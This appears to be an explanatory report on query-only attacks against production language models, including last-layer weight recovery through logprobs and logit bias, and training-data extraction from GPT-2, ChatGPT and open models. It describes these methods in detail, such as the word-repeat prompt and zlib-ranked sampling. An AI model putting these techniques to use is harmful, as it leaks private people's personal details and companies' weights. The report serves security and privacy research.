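# Extracting training data and model weights from production language models through queries

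## What a customer can see of a language model, and what is hidden

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, which produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the program continues whatever a user types. OpenAI, Google and other companies sell access to such models but keep the weights and training text private. This report is about what outsiders can learn about a model by sending it queries and reading the replies.

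*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) studies what an outsider can learn about commercial models through query-only access, which means only sending inputs and reading outputs. The outsider cannot use the server's response times or run a program on the same server. Earlier researchers had run programs on the same server to work out the sizes of a model's internal layers. The target is a production model, meaning a model that a company offers to customers as a product, together with the filters and limits around it.

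Under roughly these conditions, outsiders have recovered some of production models' training text and, in one case, the weights of a model's last layer. Both are possible because of how a model turns a prompt into a reply.

### From prompt to next token

A model reads and writes text as tokens, often words or parts of words, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000. The model processes the prompt's tokens layer by layer to compute a final internal vector, a list of numbers, for the position of the next token. The length of this vector is the model's hidden dimension, or width. In the LLaMA models it ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, far less than the vocabulary size.

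The last layer of weights, the embedding projection matrix, turns that short vector into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has a row for each token and a column for each entry of the vector. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry in the token's row by the matching entry of the vector and adds up the products. If g(p) is the final vector for a prompt p and W is the matrix, the logits are z = W · g(p).

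Logits can be any size and can be negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₗ))

Here l is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "moon", and the prompt "The cat sat on the" produced the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The table gives the resulting probabilities and their natural logarithms (the logprobs). The columns on the right show the effect of adding 3 to the logit of "moon".

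| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Logit, "moon" +3 | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 2 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
| sofa | 1 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 1 | 0.090 | −2.41 |
| moon | 0 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 3 | 0.665 | −0.41 |

The gap between "mat" and "sofa" is 1 in both logits and logprobs. The gap between any two tokens is the same in both, because softmax subtracts the same quantity (here 2.41, the logarithm of 11.11) from every logit. Logprobs therefore reveal the logits except for one shared constant. Nobody can recover that constant from the outputs, since adding 10 to all three logits would not change any probability.

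The system then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Customers can often change these probabilities through two settings. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "mat" from 0.665 to 0.867. Top-p restricts the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. With top-p set to 0.9, "moon" could never be drawn, because "mat" and "sofa" already add up to 0.91. A customer who receives only text sees the token drawn at each step, but not the logits or probabilities.

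### Base model, aligned model, product

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights until the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in real documents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the documents for GPT-4 included public internet data and data licensed from other companies. Pre-training produces a base model, which will continue half a sentence from a web page in the style of a web page.

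Further training then turns the base model into an aligned model, which follows instructions, responds like an assistant and refuses some requests. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model's weights to favor answers that people rate highly.

Alignment seems to change a model's manner much more than its knowledge. OpenAI found that the base and aligned versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and credited the exam results mainly to pre-training. If alignment leaves exam knowledge in place, there is little reason to expect it to erase memorized passages, which are specific pieces of training text stored in the weights in a form that lets the model reproduce them.

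Chat systems make memorized training text harder to extract. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe two obstacles in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. First, a chat system wraps the user's words in a template that marks whose turn it is, and the model starts writing only after the marker for the assistant's turn, so the user cannot give it half a sentence and have it simply continue the text. Second, the model may decline. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, to continue a sentence about the number of staff at the BBC, it replied that the information was incomplete, although they later showed that the model had memorized that text.

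The operator of a product built around the aligned model may also add instructions that the user never sees, cap the number of requests, and filter the text. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its developer interfaces, describes a moderation setting that has a separate model score or block input and output text.

All this makes negative results hard to interpret. If a production model fails to output a passage, the weights may never have contained it, alignment training may have suppressed it, or a filter may have blocked it, and a customer may be unable to tell which. A positive result is much easier to interpret, because the weights must have contained the passage unless the system looked it up on the web.

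### What each kind of access gives away

Developers reach a production model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it queries. APIs differ in how much they return, and the differences matter.

The most limited kind of access returns only text. A customer who wants probabilities has to estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each output appears. But text is enough for someone looking for memorized passages, because the passages appear in the text itself.

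Many APIs have returned the logprob of each token in the reply along with those of the most likely alternatives, and OpenAI lets customers ask for up to 20 per position. One such query gives probabilities that a customer would otherwise need many samples to estimate. It can also help distinguish a passage that the model reproduces with near certainty from one that it improvises. No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the logits for the whole vocabulary, which would reveal the most. OpenAI also used to return logprobs for the tokens of the prompt, through a combination of two settings that it disabled in 2023. This let a customer paste in any text and see how probable it was under the model.

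Logit bias lets the customer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and the extremes effectively ban or force a token. Customers can use the setting to keep a model's output to a fixed set of words. It can also reveal logits that logprobs alone would leave hidden. If an API showed logprobs for only the top two of the three tokens in the earlier example, "moon" would not appear without a bias. With a bias of +3, it would appear at −0.41, next to "mat" at −1.41. That puts "moon" 1 ahead, so without the bias its logit is 2 below that of "mat". Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives the complete list of logits, apart from the shared constant.

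Logit bias and logprobs together reveal much more than either does alone. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack on the last layer is about ten times cheaper when a customer can use both in the same query. The attack is still possible with logit bias alone, because a customer can adjust the bias on a token until the model only just chooses it. The bias then equals the gap between that token's logit and the logit of the token the model would otherwise have chosen.

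Fine-tuning differs from all of these because it lets the customer change the model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads at least ten example prompts with the desired answers, and OpenAI uses them to update the weights of a private version of the model. The customer never receives those weights but gains some influence over them, including over the behavior the model learned in alignment training. OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model against thirteen safety categories and blocks any model that fails. Two of the categories concern sensitive data, but OpenAI does not define any category as copying training text.

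OpenAI is phasing out this kind of access. It closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and plans to stop existing customers from starting new jobs after 6 January 2027.

Not every model returns everything its API's documentation lists. OpenAI warns that support varies, particularly for reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer. In a thread on its developer forum titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quoted the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another still got a logprob for each chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but requests for several alternative tokens crashed on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI may have changed this behaviour since, but these customers' experiments suggest that anyone who wants to know what a given model exposes has to test it.

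### The two things companies keep secret

Providers keep the training data and the weights secret. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding the model's size and architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. Google also withheld the size and architecture of PaLM-2, its main language model of 2023, and said so in the technical report, which Carlini and colleagues quote.

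The competitive reason for secrecy is plausible, since these models cost a great deal to train and a rival could save money by knowing how to do it. Carlini and colleagues interpret the safety reason as being that more information makes an attacker's job easier. OpenAI acknowledged that secrecy also has drawbacks for everyone else. It wrote that it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

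Nasr and colleagues guess that companies keep their training data secret to hide how they collect and clean it, and to protect private, user-specific or licensed material in it. If they are right about the private material, a leak of training text harms people unconnected to the company whose words or details it contains.

The weights matter mostly to the company. Anyone who had all of them could run the model without paying for it and could train away its refusals. The last layer holds a small share of the weights. In the smallest LLaMA model the researchers tested, it has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million of roughly seven billion weights, just under 2 percent.

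### Four acts that are easy to confuse

News coverage tends to run together several things that outsiders do to models, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Training data extraction makes a model output text it has memorized. Nasr and colleagues, for example, got ChatGPT to output all of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" word for word.

Membership inference tests whether the training set contained a text that the investigator already has. A novelist might compare the probability a model assigns to a page of her published book with the probabilities it assigns to similar pages she never shared. A much higher probability for the published page would be evidence that the developer trained on it. This evidence is statistical and can mislead, since the published page might just be more conventional prose. Extraction is a stronger result because it produces text the investigator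 never supplied, and a long verbatim passage is also good evidence that the training data contained it.

Exact weight recovery aims for what researchers call fidelity, meaning that the copy should give the same output as the original on every input. Carlini and colleagues recovered the weights of a single layer of ada, one of OpenAI's older and smaller models, up to a mathematical ambiguity that cannot be resolved from the model's outputs.

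A copy of a model's behaviour only has to perform about as well as the original on some range of tasks. Its weights and even its size can be entirely different. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI recommends distillation to its customers, who can collect good answers from GPT-4.1 and use them to train the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for the same job.

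Some of the confusion arises because researchers use "model stealing" for both recovering a model's weights and imitating its behaviour. A claim that someone has stolen a model is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which is meant.

### Chronology

- 2020: researchers recovered about 600 training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with public weights.
- 2023: Nasr and colleagues drew more than 10,000 training passages out of ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a word.
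- 2024: Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models.
- 2025: researchers got training text out of ChatGPT again by fine-tuning it.
- 2026: researchers reported extracting books, in some cases nearly whole, from production models of the previous year.

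## Memorized text and its first extraction from GPT-2

In pre-training, developers measure how well a model predicts a document with the loss, which is the sum of the logprobs of the document's tokens with the sign reversed. If a model gave the tokens of a three-token document probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss would be 0.69 + 0.69 + 2.30 ≈ 3.69. Training lowers the loss, and the surest way to make it tiny is to store the token that follows every passage in the training set. A model is far too small to store all of this, so it mostly learns spelling, grammar and facts that help with many documents, but nothing in the loss discourages it from copying text as well.

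Before 2020, most people assumed that large models rarely copied their training text. Privacy researchers associated leaks with overfitting, which means doing much better on training text than on new text, and large models did not overfit. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web text, going through it about twelve times, yet the model's loss was only about 10 percent lower on that text than on new text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the US patent office that copying from any given work was likely to be "at most, *de minimis*". *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed why this reasoning fails. The loss is an average, so it can be almost as high on training text as on new text even when the model has memorized a few passages and has abnormally low losses on them.

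*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) offers a theory that when rare and atypical examples make up much of a dataset, a learner may have to memorize them to come close to the best possible accuracy. The theory is about labels, such as the name of the object in a photograph, so it only suggests why a model might store whole passages of text.

### Repetition and model size

Many web pages contain the same quotations, licenses and advertisements, so a passage can occur thousands of times in a training set even after the developer has removed duplicate pages. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often 100-character strings occurred in the training data of several models and how often the models generated them. Strings that occurred ten times in the data were generated about 1,000 times as often as strings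 that occurred once. A model that reproduced random passages from its training data would have generated them only ten times as often.

They also compared two models of the same size, one trained on a large web dataset and the other on the same dataset with exact repeats of 50 tokens or more removed. In a million samples from each, the first produced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data and the second 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Repetition therefore seems to explain most copying of this kind, though the second model still copied many strings.

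The GPT-2 researchers tested how repetition and model size together affect memorization, using a page in the training set that listed many Reddit web addresses, some far more often than others. They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening that the addresses shared and drew 10,000 continuations from each model. The largest, with 1.5 billion weights, produced every address in the test that occurred at least 33 times. The middle one, with about 340 million, produced only some of these, and the smallest produced none. Removing duplicate pages would not have prevented this memorization, since all the repeats were on a single page.

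Larger models reproduce more of their training text, and their greater skill at predicting text in general, including text they have never seen, accounts for little of this effect. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* using GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data. They gave each model the start of passages from that data and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of successes by 19 percentage points. They then ran the GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text, on the same passages. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones.

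Size still affects extraction in newer models. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a measure of verbatim extraction for *The Great Gatsby* rises from 1.21 percent in Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 to 20.91 percent in the 70-billion-weight version. Developers can weaken this link. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open family of models trained with selected tokens left out of the loss, which makes it harder for a model to learn an unbroken passage. It reports that neither the 8-billion-weight nor the 70-billion-weight model reproduced book passages that the developers had put into the training data up to 128 times.

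### What counts as k-eidetic memorization

Some memorization is harmless and even necessary. A model has to memorize spellings to be useful, and GPT-2 could also complete a San Francisco street address with a correct zip code. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues wanted a definition that would identify the worrying cases, where a model can reproduce text that appeared in very few training documents.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* calls a string s extractable if some prompt c makes s the model's most likely continuation among all strings of the same length. A string is k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and appears in at most k training examples ("eidetic" memory means photographic memory). Memorization is more troubling when k is small. The MIT software license, which occurs in thousands of documents, qualifies only for a very large k, while an extractable phone number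 from a single page qualifies for k = 1.

The definition counts each web page as one example, so a string that occurs 100 times on one page and nowhere else has k = 1, even though the model saw it many times. Read literally, the definition also makes every string extractable, because a user can ask a model to repeat it. The researchers avoided this by using only short prompts.

### Generating text and ranking it

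The attack has two steps: get the model to write a great deal of text, then work out which parts of it are copies. In their first attempt, the researchers gave the largest GPT-2 nothing but a marker for the start of a text and generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each, drawing every token from the 40 that the model rated most likely. They then ranked the samples by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text:

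perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and at 0.1 it would be 10. A memorized passage should have a perplexity close to 1, because the model gives each token a probability near 1.

This method found some memorized text, including the full MIT license, but it worked badly for two reasons. First, the samples were too similar, and several hundred of them repeated the user guidelines of one streaming site. Second, many of the samples with the lowest perplexity repeated a phrase such as "I love you" over and over. Once a model starts repeating a phrase, it assigns a high probability to repeating it again, whether or not any training document contained the repetition.

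To get more varied text, the researchers also sampled in two other ways. In one, they started the temperature at 10, which makes the model's choices close to random, and lowered it to 1 over the first 20 tokens, so that samples began in unusual ways but the model could then continue a memorized passage without random choices interrupting it. In the other, they began each sample with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages they had collected separately.

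To get rid of the loops, they compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was. One such measure came from zlib, a compression program that replaces repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences. The score is the logarithm of the perplexity, divided by the number of bits in the compressed text. The table shows this score for three samples of similar length, using made-up but plausible numbers. The last column is multiplied by 1,000 to make it readable.

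| Sample | Perplexity | Log of perplexity | Bits after zlib | Score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you" in a loop | 1.2 | 0.18 | 240 | 0.76 |
| Error log from the training set | 1.5 | 0.41 | 4,800 | 0.08 |
| New paragraph of ordinary prose | 12 | 2.48 | 4,800 | 0.52 |

Ranked by perplexity, the loop comes first. Ranked by the score, the error log comes first by a wide margin and the loop comes last. The loop is easy for GPT-2 and for zlib alike, so its low perplexity is no evidence of anything. The error log is easy for GPT-2 and hard for zlib, which has no store of earlier documents to draw on, and the likeliest explanation is that GPT-2 does. (Kandpal and colleagues write the ratio the other way up, so in their paper a high score points to memorization.)

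The researchers also compared the largest GPT-2's perplexity on each text with that of each of its two smaller versions. They compared it with the same model's perplexity on the text in lower case too, since a memorized headline becomes much harder to predict without its capitals. Another score used the lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens, to catch memorized passages surrounded by new text. Together with plain perplexity and zlib, these scores gave six rankings.

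### What the researchers confirmed

The researchers paired three ways of sampling with six rankings, for 18 combinations. For each one, they removed near-duplicates and picked 100 samples from the top 1,000, which gave 1,800 candidates out of 600,000 samples. One of four researchers searched the web for each candidate and marked it as memorized if a substantial part of it matched a page exactly. OpenAI also checked the candidates against the training data. These checks confirmed 604 different memorized examples, about a third of the candidates. The table shows how many of the 100 candidates were confirmed for each combination.

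| Ranking | Start marker only | Falling temperature | Web-text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Ratio to the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to the middle GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Ratio to zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Ratio to lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |

Ranking by the zlib ratio with web-text prompts was the best combination, and 67 percent of its candidates were memorized. But it mostly found common material, such as headlines and licenses, and only one random-looking string. Comparisons with the smallest and middle GPT-2 found 13 and 10 such strings. This makes sense because a smaller model has also learned the common licenses and gives them a low perplexity too, while zlib's compression doesn't depend on how well known a text is.

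Kandpal and colleagues later showed how much these rankings depend on repetition. They tested three of them on generated text, and all three were close to guessing when a passage had occurred only once in the training data. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the best ranking caught 60 percent of heavily repeated passages and 10 percent of those that had occurred once. Even so, generating text and then ranking it had become the usual method by 2023, according to *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2023).

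The largest group of confirmed examples, 109, came from news. Others were log files, licenses, forum posts, religious texts and computer code. Names of individuals outside the news appeared in 46 examples, and contact details appeared in 32, half of them for businesses and half for private people. Some strings came from a single document, including usernames from an online chat and a random sequence of 87 characters that occurred ten times in its document. The researchers also recovered a file of 1,450 lines by letting the model continue from one code fragment.

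GPT-2 also reproduced material that its owners had since taken off the web, so deleting a page did not remove its text from the model. Its output could connect real people to events they had no part in. In one sample, it attributed a real murder to a victim of an unrelated shooting.

### Why a model with public weights started the query-only line

The attack used only GPT-2's generated text and token probabilities, not its weights, although anyone could download the weights in 2020. OpenAI was already providing the same kinds of output to customers of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through an API. The researchers picked GPT-2 because its training text came from public web pages, which limited the harm that extraction could do to people named in it. OpenAI had not released the dataset, so the researchers could not accidentally design the attack around it.

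The zlib score works with any commercial API that returns logprobs for its replies. But the lower-case comparison needs logprobs for text that the customer supplies, which OpenAI's API stopped returning in 2023.

### The limits of checking by hand

The researchers inspected 1,800 of their 600,000 samples and called their count of 604 memorized examples an "extremely loose lower bound". People had to search for each candidate, so the count and any percentage based on it depend more on the hours spent checking than on the model. Nasr and colleagues put the confirmed share at about 0.00001 percent of GPT-2's training data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues give 0.00000015 percent for the same examples, which is more than 60 times smaller. Both look too low as a share of the text, because 604 examples of just 100 characters each would come to about 0.00015 percent of 40 gigabytes.

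The choice of prompt also limited what the researchers could extract. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, and "pi is 3.14159" with the first 799. It did not reliably reproduce any of the 273 examples found with web-text prompts when given only the same few opening tokens, but it reproduced nearly all of them when given all the text that preceded the memorized part. GPT-2 had evidently memorized a good deal of text that short prompts would seldom extract.

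In 2023 Nasr and colleagues replaced the hand searches with automatic matching against trillions of words of web text. They found 165,628 different 50-token strings from the web in a billion tokens of GPT-2's output. That number is not directly comparable with the 604 examples found in 2020, since one long passage contains many such strings, but it suggests that the 2020 count missed most of the memorized text that could be extracted from GPT-2.

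## Extractable and discoverable memorization, and how each is measured

By 2023, researchers had very different estimates of how much text language models memorize. The attack on GPT-2 had confirmed only a minute fraction of 1 percent of the training data as memorized. Other researchers gave models about 50 tokens from the start of passages in their own training data and found that many could complete roughly 1 percent of the passages exactly. Nasr and colleagues thought that models might reproduce far more text when the prompt comes from their training data, or that attacks might already be extracting a great deal of memorized text that nobody recognized because they couldn't check enough of the output. To find out, they defined the two measurements separately and ran both on the same model.

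### The two definitions

Let X be the training set and Gen the procedure by which the model turns a prompt into text.

- **Extractable memorization:** an example x from X is extractably memorized if an adversary without access to X can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
- **Discoverable memorization:** if X contains a prefix p followed directly by x, then x is discoverably memorized if Gen(p) = x.

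Both definitions require an exact copy, and they differ only in where the prompt comes from. Anyone who can query a model can look for extractable memorization, but testing for discoverable memorization requires some of the training text, which usually only the developer has.

Suppose a training set contains the minutes of a village meeting, and a model reproduces the last paragraph word for word only when prompted with the 50 tokens before it. The paragraph is discoverable but not extractable in any practical sense, because someone who has never seen the minutes has no reason to type those 50 tokens. However, text counts as extractable if an adversary can construct a prompt that produces it, so a lucky guess would make the paragraph extractable. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that text can't be extracted. The distinction is also less clear for famous texts, since anybody can type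 the first line of a well-known novel.

Conversely, a model may output some memorized text only in response to unusual prompts, and ChatGPT provided many examples. Nasr and colleagues had already extracted memorized passages from it by asking it to repeat a word. They then prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages. ChatGPT completed 3.5 percent of them exactly and another 4 percent to within about five tokens. The other passages were extractable but not discoverable.

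Given the same openings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that follows instructions but does not chat, finished 75 percent of them exactly. Chat training had evidently hidden the passages from the ordinary test without removing them. An auditor who ran only that test on ChatGPT would have concluded that it had memorized very little.

### Both measurements on one model

Nasr and colleagues made their main comparison on the GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights. Carlini, Lee and colleagues had already published a list of passages from its public training set, the Pile, showing which ones the model could complete. To measure extraction, Nasr and colleagues reused a method from the GPT-2 attack. They downloaded 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, used random five-token runs from it as prompts, and generated several hundred billion tokens. Then they searched the output for the listed passages.

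| | Discoverable | Not discoverable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 | 2,417 |
| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 | 14,230 |
| Total | 5,010 | 11,637 | 16,647 |

The attack recovered 1,799 of the 5,010 discoverable passages, about 36 percent (Nasr and colleagues report 35 percent). That is a large share for an attack that prompted the model with short pieces of Wikipedia text and targeted no particular passage. It supports the second explanation for the gap, that the old attacks had worked much better than anyone could verify by hand. But the attack missed 3,211 passages that the model had certainly memorized, even after generating hundreds of billions of tokens, so better prompts could still make a large difference.

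The 618 passages in the top right are evidence against treating discoverable memorization as an upper limit. They make up 11 percent of all the passages known to be memorized, and the standard test missed them. Nasr and colleagues suspect the test missed them because it uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

These proportions probably do not hold for the Pile as a whole. About 30 percent of the listed passages were discoverable, compared with roughly 1 percent of typical training data, so the list must contain an unusually large share of memorized text.

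### Proving that an output is training text

When the training set is public, researchers can prove that a model's output is memorized by finding it in the set. Reading through hundreds of gigabytes for every search would take far too long, so Nasr and colleagues built a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted strings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The index stores only their starting positions, counted from zero, which are 5, 3, 1, 0, 4 and 2. To find out whether "nan" occurs, a program compares it with the string at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. Searching a list of a trillion positions takes about 40 such steps.

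For models with secret training sets, the researchers substituted a combination of four public training datasets: the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma. The combined text was about 9 terabytes and needed a 45-terabyte suffix array, which they split into 32 pieces so that each would fit in one machine's memory. Building the index and running every search in the paper took three weeks on a single large machine.

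A match in this collection directly proves only that the text was on the web. The inference that the model trained on it relies on how unlikely a model is to write the same long passage by chance. Nasr and colleagues therefore counted only matches of at least 50 tokens and discarded repetitive ones, such as runs of blank space or lists of numbers. To choose the length, they measured how much wording unrelated news articles share, using articles written after the newest large training sets. Excluding direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

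Fifty tokens has since become the usual standard. Cooper (2026) puts it at about 37 words in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. In a dispute over a measure that counts matches of only five words, Cooper warns that short matches may be stock phrases or wording that the prompt supplied. Nasr and colleagues admit that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. The choice changes how much memorization they find, but models kept the same ranking when they tried 40 or 100 tokens. The main drawback is that this threshold misses short secrets, since a phone number or an email address on its own will never reach 50 tokens.

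The method also misses longer passages that came from training data outside the 9 terabytes. To see how often this happens, the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 ChatGPT outputs. They found 150 on the web, while the automatic search had found 70. Some of the difference arose because the human searchers accepted nearly exact copies, and gaps in the collection probably explain much of the rest. An earlier projection, based on how the number of matches grew with the size of the collection, had suggested that doubling the collection would add only about 20 percent more matches. But that projection assumed that the new text would resemble the old, and OpenAI may well have trained on kinds of text that the four collections cover poorly.

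### Rates in the models of 2023

Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of 17 models with downloadable weights. Nine were fully open, so they could check the output against the training data. The other eight had undisclosed training sets, so they checked the output against the 9-terabyte collection instead. They called these eight semi-closed, and put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in the same group even though its weights are also secret. A billion tokens from it would have cost about $2,000, so they generated far less and extrapolated.

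The table's third column gives the share of output tokens that belong to a copied run of at least 50 tokens. The fourth gives the number of different 50-token strings the researchers found, and the last gives their estimate of how many they would find by generating more.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Copied tokens | Different strings | Estimated strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open training data* | | | | |
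| RedPajama | 3 | 0.772% | 1,597,000 | 7,235,000 |
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2,900,000 | 11,330,000 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | 0.160% | 365,000 | 2,108,000 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 0.236% | 445,000 | 2,603,000 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 591,000 | 3,565,000 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,000 | 4,367,000 |
| Pythia, deduplicated | 1.4 | 0.578% | 838,000 | 4,148,000 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,000 | 6,762,000 |
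| Pythia, deduplicated | 6.9 | 0.596% | 1,314,000 | 6,762,000 |
| *Undisclosed training data* | | | | |
| LLaMA | 7 | 0.294% | 628,000 | 3,268,000 |
| LLaMA | 65 | 0.789% | 2,935,000 | 16,717,000 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.515% | 1,323,000 | 7,724,000 |
| Falcon | 7 | 0.069% | 102,000 | 606,000 |
| Falcon | 40 | 0.122% | 200,000 | 1,287,000 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 0.135% | 166,000 | 692,000 |
| OPT | 1.3 | 0.031% | 39,000 | 235,000 |
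| OPT | 6.7 | 0.094% | 109,000 | 577,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | secret | 0.852% | not given | 1,789,000 |

About one token in 117 (0.852 percent) from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct belonged to a passage copied from the web. That was the highest rate among the semi-closed models, though the larger RedPajama model exceeded it. These rates can overstate how much a model reveals, because a model that wrote out the same license a thousand times would have a high rate while revealing almost nothing. Counting distinct strings avoids this problem, and within each family the count grew with the size of the model.

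Longer training also seems to increase memorization. Meta trained LLaMA on more text than makes the best use of training compute for a model of its size, to get a better model that still takes little compute to run, and it produced a lot of memorized text. OPT, an earlier Meta family that had comparatively little training, produced the least. Surprisingly, the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text slightly more often than the ordinary ones. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to coarse deduplication, which fits with the much larger effect that Kandpal and colleagues got by removing repeated runs of 50 tokens.

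Comparisons between families are less reliable, since a model will appear to leak more if its training data resembles the 9-terabyte collection. Mistral and Falcon have similar accuracy at 7 billion weights, yet the researchers found 13 times as many strings from Mistral. They doubt that the choice of collection could explain so large a difference. The collection also includes RefinedWeb, a subset of Falcon's training data, so it should if anything have favored finding Falcon's copies.

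### Estimating the total

All of these counts depend on how much text the researchers generated. Pythia with 1.4 billion weights yielded more memorized text at first than GPT-Neo with 6 billion, but it ran low on new passages sooner, and GPT-Neo turned out to have memorized more. Nasr and colleagues therefore wanted to estimate how much they would find if they generated text forever.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They can catch and mark 100 fish, release them, and later catch 50 more. If 10 of the 50 are marked, about a fifth of the fish in the lake are probably marked, so the estimated total is 100 × 50 / 10 = 500.

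This works only if every fish is equally easy to catch, but some memorized passages come out far more often than others. A model may write out a famous license very often and an obscure forum post once in a billion tokens. In a lake of 1,000 fish where 100 are nine times as easy to catch as the rest, about half of each catch will be these easy fish. If the first catch marks 100 fish, a second catch of 50 will contain around 14 marked ones, most of them easy fish. The estimate is then about 360, little more than a third of the true number.

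The researchers instead used a method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which is based on how many times each string has appeared. The chance that the next memorized string will be new is roughly the number of strings seen exactly once, divided by the number of sightings so far. If 1,000 sightings include 300 strings that have appeared only once, that chance is about 30 percent. To estimate further ahead, a program simulates the next sighting using these probabilities, updates the tallies, recalculates and repeats. The method works better when some strings are much more likely to appear than others, because a license that appears 500 times adds nothing to the count of strings seen once.

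The method still underestimated the total. From a billion tokens of GPT-Neo's output, it predicted about 3.6 million different strings, and three other estimators from ecology gave between 2.3 and 2.5 million. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million. A small sample gives little information about strings too rare to have appeared in it, and the prediction stabilized only after about 500 million sightings. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat the estimates in the table as lower limits. They estimate that GPT-Neo could emit nearly a gigabyte of its training data, and that storing it uses about 10 percent of the model's capacity.

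### From yes or no to a probability

The test for discoverable memorization gives a yes or no from one attempt, usually with greedy decoding, so it can miss memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got the first 36 tokens of a passage right. The model then ranked the true next token second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the continuation diverged. When sampling from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole passage exactly.

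They call a passage (n, p)-discoverable if n attempts would produce it at least once with a probability of at least p. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the number needed is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

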